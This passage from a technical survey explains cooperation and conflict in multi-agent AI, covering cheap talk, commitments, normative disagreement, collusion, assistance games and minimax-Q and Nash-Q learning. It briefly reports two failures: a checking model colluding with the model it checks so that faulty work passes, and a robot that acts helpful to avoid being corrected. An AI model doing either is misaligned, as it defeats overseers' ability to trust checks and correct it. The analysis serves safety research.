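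When interests conflict, a better understanding of the other agent can make cooperation harder. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma ten times, and both know that the tenth round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round. Nothing they do in the ninth round can then affect the tenth, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and so on back to the first. Each step back requires another level of knowledge about what the other agent knows. Dafoe and colleagues point out that agents with fewer levels than there are rounds can't complete this reasoning, so some cooperation can survive. With a shared reward, extra knowledge never lowers the value of the best joint policy, because the agents can always ignore it.

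### Communication

Agents with a shared reward still have trouble communicating. They need a common vocabulary, and their messages may have to be short or may arrive late. A message to a rover on Mars, for example, takes between 3 and 23 minutes. But the agents have no reason to deceive one another. A rescuer who receives the signal "right" might say "left", but because this helps the team only if the partner knows to read "left" as "right", it would be a code rather than a lie.

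The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 how a conflict of interest limits what agents can tell each other. Their model is about cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and commit nobody to anything. In its best-known example, a sender learns a number $\theta$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action $y$. Their payoffs are

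$$R_{\text{receiver}} = -(y - \theta)^2, \qquad R_{\text{sender}} = -(y - \theta - b)^2.$$

The receiver wants the action to equal $\theta$, while the sender wants it to equal $\theta + b$. If $b$ is 0, they share a reward, so the sender can report $\theta$, the receiver can act on the report, and both get the maximum payoff of 0.

Suppose instead that $b$ is 0.1. If the receiver took every report at face value, the sender would add 0.1 to each one, so exact honest reporting is not an equilibrium, but vaguer reporting can be. In the most informative equilibrium, the sender says only whether $\theta$ is below or above 0.3, and the receiver responds with 0.15 or 0.65. A sender who sees exactly 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so either message is equally good. A sender who sees any other number prefers the response to the true message. The receiver's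 average loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 with no message. If $b$ is 0.25 or more, no equilibrium conveys any information.

If a modeller gives both agents the sum of these payoffs, the best action is $\theta + b/2$, and the sender benefits from reporting $\theta$ accurately. This solution requires honest reports, but in the original problem the sender gains by exaggerating.

Experiments with learning agents have found a similar difference. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Kris Cao and colleagues trained pairs of agents to divide a set of items. Each agent had private values for the items. The agents could make proposals in a fixed format and exchange symbols that had no meaning at the start. Selfish agents learned to negotiate through the proposals but didn't learn to use the symbols effectively. Prosocial agents, whose reward included the other agent's, did.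 *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) points out that the experiment did not pair agents that had trained independently, so it doesn't show whether the prosocial agents' language would work with an agent they hadn't trained with. The result is still a reason not to test a communication channel only on agents with a shared reward, since the same channel may be of little use to agents with conflicting interests.

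Agents whose interests conflict can sometimes communicate through costly signals, actions that are too hard to fake. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a student demonstrating aptitude by earning a good grade in a hard course. With a shared reward, such a signal would waste effort, because a plain message would be just as believable.

### Commitment

Even agents that understand each other perfectly and can talk freely may fail to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each gains 1 by breaking a promise to cooperate. An unconditional commitment by one agent doesn't help, because the other then gets 3 for defecting and 2 for cooperating. If the row agent can instead make a conditional commitment, binding itself to cooperate if and only if the column agent does, the column agent will cooperate, because mutual cooperation is worth 2 to it and mutual defection is worth 1.

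Agents can also use commitments to take advantage of others, as in the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve.

| Chicken | Straight | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Straight** | 0, 0 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| **Swerve** | 0.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If two drivers are heading toward each other and one can credibly commit to driving straight, the other does best to swerve. The commitment prevents a crash, but it also gives the committed driver the better outcome, and if both commit, they crash. For this reason, Dafoe and colleagues warn that research on cooperative capabilities may improve agents' ability to coerce one another.

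Agents that share a reward don't need commitments to keep them cooperating, because the best joint policy is already an equilibrium and no agent can gain by deviating from it. Threats are pointless as well, because an agent that carried one out would lose as much as the agent it threatened. If the two drivers each received the sum of their payoffs, they would each get 2 in every case except a crash, so it would no longer matter to them who gave way.

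Dafoe and colleagues list several possible commitment devices, which are ways for machines to make their promises credible: reputation systems, trusted third parties, contracts that execute automatically and secure hardware. Testing one of these on two agents that share a reward wouldn't show whether it works, because the agents would keep their promises without it.

### Institutions

Institutions are the rules and expectations that structure how a group behaves. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish conventions, which sustain themselves, from norms, which people enforce with rewards and sanctions. Driving on the left is a convention, because nobody wants to be the only driver on the right. Agents with a shared reward may need conventions, but they don't need sanctions.

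In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a fine of more than 1 for defecting makes cooperation each agent's best choice whatever the other does. If the agents will meet again, they may not need an outside authority to impose a fine. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, cooperating throughout is worth $2/(1-\gamma)$ to each agent and defecting now is worth $3 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so cooperation is an equilibrium if $\gamma$ is at least 0.5. With a shared reward, no agent has a reason to defect, and punishing one agent would lower every agent's reward.

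Mechanism design studies rules that give self-interested participants a reason to behave in a socially desirable way, often by telling the truth. Suppose two robots with different owners both need the same charger. Using it first is worth 5 to one and 3 to the other, but only the robots know this. If the charger goes to whichever robot reports the higher value, both will exaggerate. But if the winner must also pay the amount the other reported, neither can gain by lying. When both are honest, the robot with the value of 5 pays 3 and gains 2. The other could win only by reporting more than 5, and would then pay 5 for something worth 3 to it.

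Two robots with a shared reward would tell the truth without a payment, and a payment between them would change neither robot's reward because both receive the same total. Researchers can therefore use a shared-reward model to find the best order for the robots to charge in, but not to compare auctions, voting systems or congestion charges by how well they resist manipulation.

### When several outcomes count as cooperating

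In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is obvious what the agents should try to achieve together. In many real negotiations, several outcomes would benefit everyone, but the participants disagree about which is best. Stastny and colleagues call these situations bargaining problems, which they define as games with at least two Pareto-optimal equilibria that the agents rank differently.

The Battle of the Sexes is a simple example, but its symmetry suggests a fair solution. The two people can toss a coin they both see, which gives each an expected payoff of 1.5. Stastny and colleagues point out that every impartial measure of social welfare recommends this when a shared coin is available. In an asymmetric version, the measures disagree:

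| Asymmetric Battle of the Sexes | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Meeting at A gives the larger total, 5 instead of 4, while meeting at B gives the larger minimum, 2 instead of 1. A fair coin toss between them gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, whose product of 4.5 is higher than the 4 at either place. Each choice follows from a reasonable principle. If two AI systems' deployers train them to follow different principles, the systems may fail to agree even though both are trying to be fair. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

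A modeller who replaces the two payoffs with a shared reward must first choose one of these principles. Maximising the total leads to A, and maximising the minimum leads to B. Either choice removes the agents' disagreement from the model, because they disagree about which single reward the pair should maximise.

To see how much this matters, Stastny and colleagues tested methods that are good at producing cooperation in social dilemmas. In LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"), each agent accounts for how its policy will affect what the other learns next. LOLA agents cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma even with partners from other training runs. In the repeated asymmetric game, they often failed to cooperate with such partners because different runs had settled on different cooperative outcomes. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier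 draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, reports average payoffs per round of 2.69 and 1.34 for agents that trained together, but only 1.30 and 0.70 for agents from different runs.

A second method gives each agent an explicit welfare measure. The agent follows a policy that maximises this measure and punishes a partner that defects. The draft compares agents that maximise the total with agents that also penalise inequality:

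| What the two agents maximise | Trained together | Trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise the total | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| Both penalise inequality | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| One of each | not applicable | 0.00, 0.00 |

Agents with the same principle did almost as well with strangers as with their training partners, but those with different principles got nothing because one kept choosing A and the other kept choosing B. In a more complex grid game, Stastny and colleagues also found that agents sometimes mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for defection and punished it.

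One remedy is to make the agents more flexible. Stastny and colleagues built agents that accept several welfare measures and switch at random among them when a partner seems to be following a different one. In the asymmetric game, such agents failed to coordinate only if they had no acceptable measure in common. But other agents can exploit this flexibility. The draft illustrates the problem with a version in which each agent announces in advance which measures it will accept. The pair picks at random from the measures both accept, and gets nothing if there are none. The most relevant payoffs are:

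| Row agent accepts | Column agent accepts only equality | Column agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the total** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Two flexible agents do reasonably well, but each could do better by refusing to compromise. If both refuse, both get nothing. This is again the structure of Chicken, with stubbornness in place of driving straight. The draft runs the same procedure on a pure coordination game, in which both agents receive 1 for choosing the same action, whichever it is. In that game, accepting either action never lowers an agent's reward. A designer who tested agents only on such games would conclude that they should be as flexible as possible, and would learn nothing about how stubborn partners might take advantage of them.

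In these experiments, the agents play small games and know each other's rewards. The flexible agents choose from a short list of welfare measures that the researchers wrote. Real negotiators may disagree about the facts or about principles not on any list, and they have reasons to misrepresent what they want. The results show that normative disagreement can stop otherwise cooperative agents from cooperating, but not how often it will.

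### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into three kinds, according to the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate.

| Failure | Agents' interests | Should they cooperate? | Can a shared reward represent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Yes | Yes |
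| Conflict | Partly opposed | Yes | No |
| Collusion | Partly opposed, or the same | No | Only if the reward includes the harm to others |

Two agents can have symmetric aims without having the same interests. If each wants a prize that only one can win, their interests conflict. Their interests are the same if they belong to a team that wins or loses the prize together.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate miscoordination with a driving test of language models. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to yield to emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to yield by moving left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in only 2. Both models had the same goal of letting the vehicle through, so a Dec-POMDP can describe the problem in full.

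Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that leaves room for a Pareto improvement. This includes wars and lawsuits, but also much smaller failures. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Each user gains a little, but if every assistant does it, nobody can get a table. A shared reward that counted all the diners would make each assistant book only what its user needs, so the model would leave out a problem that real restaurants would still have.

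This omission could become more serious as AI improves. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to reduce miscoordination, but they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse. Their reason is that more capable agents are better at pursuing aims that clash with what other people want. If they are right, the failures that a shared reward can represent are the ones most likely to fade without special attention.

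Collusion is cooperation that harms somebody else. The Prisoner's Dilemma can describe two sellers who each set a high or low price, with the high price as the cooperative action. Adding their customers, with gains chosen for illustration, gives the following:

| Prices | Sellers' profits | Customers' gain | Sellers' total | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 2, 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
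| One high, one low | 0, 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Both low | 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

If the shared reward is the sellers' total profit, the best joint policy is for both sellers to charge high prices. This counts as complete success in the model, although it is the worst outcome for sellers and customers taken together, because the customers aren't agents in the model and the reward leaves out their losses.

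The modeller can fix this by adding the customers' gain to the reward, and both sellers then charge low prices. But they do so because they now care about their customers as much as about their own profits. A regulator still can't use the model to find out whether sellers who care only about profit will learn to keep prices high, or what rules would stop them. Hammond and colleagues cite evidence that this happens in practice. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and the cited research found that margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing sellers.

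Some methods for making AI safe also depend on agents not cooperating with each other. For example, a developer may use one model to check another's work. If both models are rewarded for every task that passes the check, their best joint policy may be to let faulty work through. A Dec-POMDP can represent this behaviour, but only as good teamwork unless the reward penalises the faults. Hammond and colleagues count undesirable cooperation between agents with matching interests as a form of collusion, and describe the agents as jointly misaligned.

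### What researchers have studied

If shared rewards leave out so much, it matters how much research relies on them. Dafoe and colleagues examine what researchers pay attention to in two ways, and both mainly concern games of pure conflict.

Dafoe and colleagues first consider how many kinds of game there are. Suppose two agents have two actions each and neither is indifferent between any two of the four outcomes. Each agent can rank the outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 576 pairs of rankings. Relabelling either agent's actions doesn't change the game, so these pairs count each game four times, and there are $576/4 = 144$ distinct games. They observe that the agents have some common interest in the overwhelming majority of these games, and conclude that pure conflict is rare.

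Full agreement is just as rare in the same count. The agents have identical rankings in $24/4 = 6$ of the 144 games and exactly opposite rankings in another 6. The remaining 132 are mixed-motive games, so a shared reward can reproduce both agents' rankings in only about 4% of the total. This percentage doesn't measure how common full agreement is in practice, because the count gives every game equal weight and real payoffs aren't drawn at random. For example, a company that builds a team of robots gives them a shared reward on purpose.

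The second piece of evidence is a citation analysis. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers about multi-agent problems by whether the agents' interests were common, mixed or conflicting, then looked at which of these papers different fields cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, about 10% to 15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

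These figures suggest that machine learning has paid unusual attention to pure conflict, but they cover only one of the three categories, so they aren't evidence that it has paid too much attention to shared rewards. They are also approximate. A keyword can put a paper in the wrong category, and a few famous results on chess or Go can attract many citations even if few people work on those games. The analysis dates from 2020, so it misses any change since then.

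Dafoe and colleagues wrote that multi-agent reinforcement learning seemed to be turning towards games of pure common interest, such as Hanabi and Overcooked, and that research on mixed motives was growing too. Five years later, Hammond and colleagues judged that most work on multi-agent systems had until recently focused on either pure cooperation or pure competition. They give examples of both but no count, so this is informed opinion. Their judgement fits a practical explanation, which is that mixed-motive games generally lack the clear optimum that a shared reward provides. They also generally lack the guarantee available in two-agent zero-sum games, where an equilibrium policy secures a certain payoff whatever the opponent does.

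### A reward that only one person knows

One important use of a shared reward in AI safety is the assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this task into a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the reward

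$$R(s, a^{\mathbf{H}}, a^{\mathbf{R}}; \theta),$$

where $a^{\mathbf{H}}$ is the person's action, $a^{\mathbf{R}}$ is the robot's, and $\theta$ describes what the person wants. The person knows $\theta$ from the start, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. Both see the state and each other's actions.

A shared reward leaves open some questions about another agent's preferences, because the robot still has to find out what the person wants. But it removes any doubt about whether the robot wants the person to get it.

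Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items in any combination, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Making two staples is worth 1.02, while making one of each is worth 1. But if the robot sees two staples, it concludes that the person clearly prefers them and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does better by making one of each, which loses 0.02 now but gains 4.1 from what the robot makes. In the best joint policy, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A person who ignored the robot would make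 one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5.

The shared reward thus gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone programming either behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulations where a robot had to learn which parts of a grid were valuable. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that collected as much reward as possible.

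An assistance game is a Dec-POMDP, but an easier one than most. The only private information is $\theta$, so the coordinator described in the previous section needs to track only the state and the robot's belief about $\theta$. But the coordinator must prescribe an action for the person for every possible $\theta$. With three actions and ten possible values of $\theta$, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ prescriptions to choose from. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the person has full information to make the problem exponentially easier while still finding an optimal solution. Its method also relaxes the assumption that the person acts perfectly rationally. In the larger problems this method could solve, the person still taught and the robot still interpreted the person's actions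 as teaching.

The model makes other demanding assumptions. The person must know $\theta$, the robot must start with the right set of possibilities for it, and the two must agree before the game begins on how to interpret each other's actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this last assumption clearly infeasible in reality and leave the coordination problem to future work. Most importantly, the model assumes that the robot's reward is the person's reward, so it describes what an aligned robot would do. It can't represent a robot that has acquired a different goal and acts helpful to avoid being corrected, because that robot would need its own reward function.

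A second person brings the conflict of interest back, even if the robot is perfectly aligned. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the "vertical" problem of getting a machine to do what its user wants from the "horizontal" problem of getting several users, or their machines, to cooperate. If two people want different things and the vertical problem is solved for both, each person shares a reward function with their own machine, but the two pairs have different reward functions.

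The people might instead share one machine. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study this case in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, where one robot tries to maximise the sum of several people's payoffs without knowing those payoffs. The people may then have a reason to mislead the robot.

The office-supplies example shows how. Suppose Ann's $\theta$ is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.1, and the robot asks each of them for it. The robot's three options are worth the following:

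| Robot makes | Value to Ann | Value to Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 54 | 9 | 63 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 90 staples | 36 | 81 | 117 |

If Ann and Ben are both honest, the robot makes 90 staples. But if Ann says her $\theta$ is 1, the robot calculates a total of 99 for paperclips, 100 for 50 of each and 81 for staples, so it makes 50 of each. Ann gains 14 by lying and Ben loses 31. Ben can't undo this by exaggerating too, because even if he claims a $\theta$ of 0, 50 of each has the highest apparent total.

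If Ann, Ben and the robot all received the sum of Ann's and Ben's payoffs, Ann would lose 17 by lying, so she would tell the truth. As in the cheap-talk example, the shared reward removes the reason to lie by assumption.

A theorem published by the philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 limits what better rules can achieve here. It covers procedures that involve no randomness, can lead to three or more outcomes, and don't let any single person always dictate the result. Gibbard proved that under any such procedure, somebody will sometimes have to choose strategically, because their best choice depends on what the others do. The theorem applies to procedures that must work for every possible set of preferences, so limiting the situation to certain preferences can avoid the problem.

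Fickinger and colleagues look for one in what people do instead of what they say. In their model, the people first work for themselves while the robot watches, and the robot then acts for the group. To mislead the robot, a person now has to do less rewarding work. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and Zhuang (2020) prove that honest behaviour is each person's best choice, whatever the others do, if the people earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own work. In the office-supplies example, their share is far too small. Ann's own two items are worth at most 1.2 to her, so even if she lost all of that by misleading the robot, she would still gain 12.8 overall.

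## Giving each agent its own reward

A model can represent Ann's reason for misleading the robot only if it gives Ann and Ben separate reward functions, as stochastic games and POSGs do. Each joint policy then has one value per agent, $(V_1^{\pi}, \dots, V_n^{\pi})$. Usually no joint policy is best for every agent, so anyone solving the model must first decide what counts as a solution.

### Several equilibria and no agreed best one

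When each agent has its own reward, the usual solution concept is a Nash equilibrium, but a game can have several, and they can favour different agents. The three equilibria of the Battle of the Sexes are worth (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2/3, 2/3) to the row and column agents. Both agents prefer either of the first two to the third, but they disagree about which of those two is better. An agent that has computed all three still doesn't know which one to play. If the row agent plays its part in the first and the column agent plays its part in the second, they go to different places and get nothing, although each is following an equilibrium policy.

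With a shared reward, any convention for choosing between equally good equilibria will do. With separate rewards, a convention has winners and losers.

Game theorists have proposed tests for choosing between equilibria. One is to choose the equilibrium that is better for everyone, which in the stag hunt means both hunting stag. Another is to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one that is riskier to abandon. For two agents with two actions each, this is the equilibrium with the larger product of what each agent would lose by being the only one to leave it. In the stag hunt, that is both hunting hare, with a product of $3 \times 3 = 9$ against $1 \times 1 = 1$ for stag. Garrido-Merchán notes that agents that learn independently, with some noise, tend to end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium even when another is better for all of them. Neither test gives an answer in the Battle of the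 Sexes, because no meeting place is better for both agents and both equilibria have the same product, 2 in the original game and 4 in the asymmetric version.

Repeating a game usually adds equilibria. Suppose two patient agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma forever in a three-round cycle. Both cooperate in two of the rounds, and in the third the row agent defects while the column agent cooperates. If either agent departs from the cycle, both defect permanently. The row agent averages 7/3 per round and the column agent 4/3, which is more than the 1 it would get from permanent defection, so it keeps to the cycle. Swapping the roles gives an equilibrium that favours the column agent. Roughly, by what game theorists call folk theorems, any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if agents are patient enough and each averages more than it could guarantee itself alone.

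### Zero-sum games with many states

The problem of choosing an equilibrium disappears when two agents have exactly opposed rewards. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a finite zero-sum game for two agents, the highest expected payoff one agent can guarantee itself equals the lowest expected payoff the other can hold it to. Every equilibrium gives this same payoff, called the value of the game, and an agent can play its part in any equilibrium without knowing which one its opponent has chosen.

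Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, extended this result to games that move between states. According to Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, his was the first general model of a game that unfolds over time, and he proved that it has an equilibrium in stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. If the first agent picks action $a$ with probability $p(a)$ and the opponent picks $o$, the value of a state to the first agent is

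$$V(s) = \max_{p} \min_{o} \sum_{a} p(a)\Big[R(s,a,o) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,o,s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

The brackets contain the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, as in an MDP, but here the agent prepares for the opponent's most damaging reply.

Suppose a seeker looks for a hider in one of two rooms, A and B. Room A has a way out, so the hider escapes if it is in A while the seeker looks in B.

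| | Hider in A | Hider in B |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeker looks in A** | Found: 1 | Try again |
| **Seeker looks in B** | Escaped: 0 | Found: 1 |

The numbers are the seeker's rewards, and the hider's rewards are their negatives. With a discount factor of 0.75, trying again has value $0.75V$, where $V$ is the value of the whole game to the seeker. If the seeker looks in A with probability $p$, its expected reward is $p$ when the hider is in A and $0.75Vp + (1-p)$ when the hider is in B. The seeker guarantees itself the most by choosing $p$ to make these equal, which gives $V = p = 2/3$. The seeker looks in A two-thirds of the time, and the hider hides there one-third of the time.

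Shapley's equation can also be used to calculate $V$. Putting a guess for $V$ into the right-hand side gives a better guess, and the step is then repeated. Starting from 0, the seeker's value becomes 0.5, then 0.615, 0.65 and 0.661. Because of the discount factor, each round removes at least a quarter of the remaining error, so the method converges from any starting guess and the answer is unique. However, the answer can be irrational even when the rewards, probabilities and discount factor are all fractions, which cannot happen in an MDP. With a discount factor of 0.5, for example, the seeker's value is $2 - \sqrt{2}$.

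Shapley used a chance of stopping instead of a discount factor, and the lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* show why this keeps the totals finite. If the game stops after each step with probability at least $\sigma$ and no payoff is larger than $M$, the expected total is at most $M + (1-\sigma)M + (1-\sigma)^2M + \dots = M/\sigma$. In the example, the discount factor of 0.75 is equivalent to a 25% chance that time runs out after each failed search.

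### Learning to play against the worst case

Shapley's method requires the transition probabilities. In 1994, Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, showed how an agent could learn a zero-sum game from experience. His method, minimax-Q, adapts Q-learning, in which a single agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much it will earn by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. Minimax-Q adds the opponent's action to the estimate. After receiving reward $r$ and reaching state $s'$, the agent updates

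$$Q(s,a,o) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,],$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much weight the new experience gets. It then recalculates the value of the state it left:

$$V(s) = \max_{p} \min_{o} \sum_{a} p(a)\,Q(s,a,o).$$

Suppose the seeker currently estimates that the game is worth 0.6 and that looking in A while the hider is in B is worth 0.4. If that happens and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the second estimate becomes $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times (0 + 0.75 \times 0.6) = 0.405$. The seeker then solves the game again with the new number. To find the best probabilities, it has to solve a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, after every step, which Littman saw as a drawback.

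He tested the method on a simple soccer game. Two players move on a four-by-five grid, and whoever carries the ball into the correct goal scores. A player that tries to enter the other's square loses the ball, so a defender can block any predictable attacker forever by standing where the attacker wants to go.

Littman trained two policies with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, for a million steps each. In each pair, one policy trained against an opponent that moved at random and the other against a second learner of the same kind. He then fixed each policy and tested it against three opponents, including one trained to beat that policy. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

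| Policy | Random opponent | Hand-written opponent | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, trained against random | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The policy with the best record against the hand-written opponent never scored against its challenger, because Q-learning produces deterministic policies and the challengers learned to block them. The minimax-Q policies did much better but still lost more often than they won, whereas a policy that had fully learned this symmetric game would have broken even. Littman's description of the better one as only barely beatable is generous, since it lost five of every eight games.

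Preparing for the worst case also made the minimax-Q policy slower to score. In 100,000 steps against the random opponent, the minimax-Q policy that had trained on that opponent completed 6,500 games, while the Q-learning policy with the same training completed 11,300. Both won nearly all their games.

Preparing for the worst loses more reward when the other agent isn't an enemy. In the Battle of the Sexes, a row agent that does this chooses A with probability 1/3, which guarantees it an average of 2/3 whatever the column agent does. If the column agent reasons in the same way, each gets only 2/3 on average, no more than in the equilibrium that both like least. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cautious choice is to defect. Littman acknowledges that the zero-sum assumption makes it impossible to study cooperation. Like a shared reward, this assumption lets the modeller write a single reward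 function, but one agent maximises it and the other minimises it.

### Learning when interests partly conflict

Nash-Q, which Junling Hu and Michael Wellman proposed in 1998, extends the idea to any pattern of rewards. Each agent keeps a table of estimates for every agent, including itself, and for every joint action. When the group reaches state $s'$, the current estimates for that state form a one-shot game, called a stage game. The agent finds a Nash equilibrium of the stage game and uses the equilibrium payoffs as the value of $s'$:

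$$Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}) + \alpha\,[\,r_i + \gamma\,\text{Nash}_i(s')\,].$$

In a zero-sum stage game, every equilibrium gives the same payoffs, so $\text{Nash}_i(s')$ is a definite number. In other games, equilibria can give different payoffs, so $\text{Nash}_i(s')$ may not have a single value. Suppose the row agent can stay at home for a reward of 1.5 or go out and play the Battle of the Sexes at the next step, with no discounting. Going out is worth 2 if the two agents will meet at A and 1 if they will meet at B. The row agent needs to know which equilibrium will follow to choose its first action, but the rewards alone don't determine that.

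The convergence proof for Nash-Q needs assumptions that remove this ambiguity. *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gave a counterexample to a lemma in the original proof and showed that the lemma holds under stronger assumptions. The later proof requires every stage game that arises during learning to have an equilibrium of the same special kind, and the agents to use that equilibrium in their updates. Two kinds will do:

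- A global optimum gives every agent its highest possible payoff.
- A saddle point is an equilibrium in which no agent does worse if the others deviate.

Every game with a shared reward has a global optimum, and every two-agent zero-sum game has a saddle point. The Prisoner's Dilemma also has a saddle point, at mutual defection, because an agent that defects gains 2 if the other switches to cooperating. The Battle of the Sexes has neither, because no outcome gives both agents 2 and in each equilibrium an agent can lose if the other deviates. So the theorem covers only games where the choice of equilibrium is easy, not those where the agents would have to negotiate it.

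*Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) tested Nash-Q on two grid games for two players. In both, the stage games violated the assumptions of its convergence proof. Learning still converged every time in the first game, which has a single set of equilibrium values, so the assumptions are stricter than necessary. It sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three sets. Agents were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path with Nash-Q than with single-agent Q-learning, and both did better even if only one of them used Nash-Q.

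In 2003, Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall used correlated equilibria instead. In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted device recommends an action to each agent, and no agent gains by disobeying if the others obey. The shared coin toss in the Battle of the Sexes, worth 1.5 to each person, is an example. A linear program can find correlated equilibria, but there are more of them than Nash equilibria, so the agents need a rule for choosing one. Greenwald and Hall proposed several rules, including maximising the agents' total payoff and maximising the smallest payoff. These two rules select different equilibria in the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, so the programmer who picks the rule settles the agents' dispute before they begin to learn.

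These methods also need a lot of information. An agent using Nash-Q has to observe every agent's rewards, which the agents' owners may prefer to hide if their interests conflict. Some requirement of this kind is hard to avoid. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that, within a broad class of rules for adjusting behaviour over time, no rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game if each agent's adjustments ignore the other agents' payoffs.

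Recent research has relaxed the information requirement mostly for games in which agents' interests are directly opposed or identical. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) reviews several methods that converge in zero-sum games, including two in which each agent learns only from its own payoffs. Researchers later proved that some of the other methods also converge when interests are identical. The paper's own method is for the same two classes. Markov potential games, described earlier, also have a convergence guarantee, but they too are an exception among games with separate rewards.

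### Planning with private information

The 2004 algorithm by Hansen and colleagues for POSGs builds long plans out of shorter ones, as in POMDP planning. It also deletes any policy that an agent never has a reason to use, an idea from game theory.

The algorithm represents a policy as a tree. At the top is the agent's next action, and there is one branch for each observation that might follow, leading to a smaller tree for the remaining steps. The algorithm begins with trees for the final step, which are single actions, and works backwards:

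1. For each agent, build every tree that starts with some action and continues, after each observation, with one of the trees kept from the previous round.
2. Calculate what each new tree is worth to its agent in every state and against every combination of trees the other agents might be using.
3. Delete a tree if the agent's other trees, or some random mixture of them, do at least as well in all of those cases.
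4. Check the other agents' trees again, because they now have fewer possibilities to prepare for. Continue until nothing more can go.
5. Return to the first step and make the trees one level deeper.

The condition in the third step is a linear program. Agent $i$'s tree $q$ can go if there are probabilities $p(k)$ for its other trees such that

$$\sum_{k \neq q} p(k)\, v_k(s, q_{-i}) \;\ge\; v_q(s, q_{-i}) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every } q_{-i},$$

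where $v_k(s, q_{-i})$ is the value of tree $k$ in state $s$ when the others use trees $q_{-i}$. An agent's belief in this algorithm is therefore a probability for each combination of a hidden state and the other agents' future plans. Hansen and colleagues describe the others' plans as part of the agent's state space.

Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma twice and each observes the other's first move. In the final round, defecting is better whatever the other agent does, so the algorithm deletes "cooperate". It then builds only two of each agent's eight possible trees for the two rounds, "cooperate, then defect" and "defect, then defect", and never builds the other six, which include tit-for-tat. The next test deletes "cooperate, then defect".

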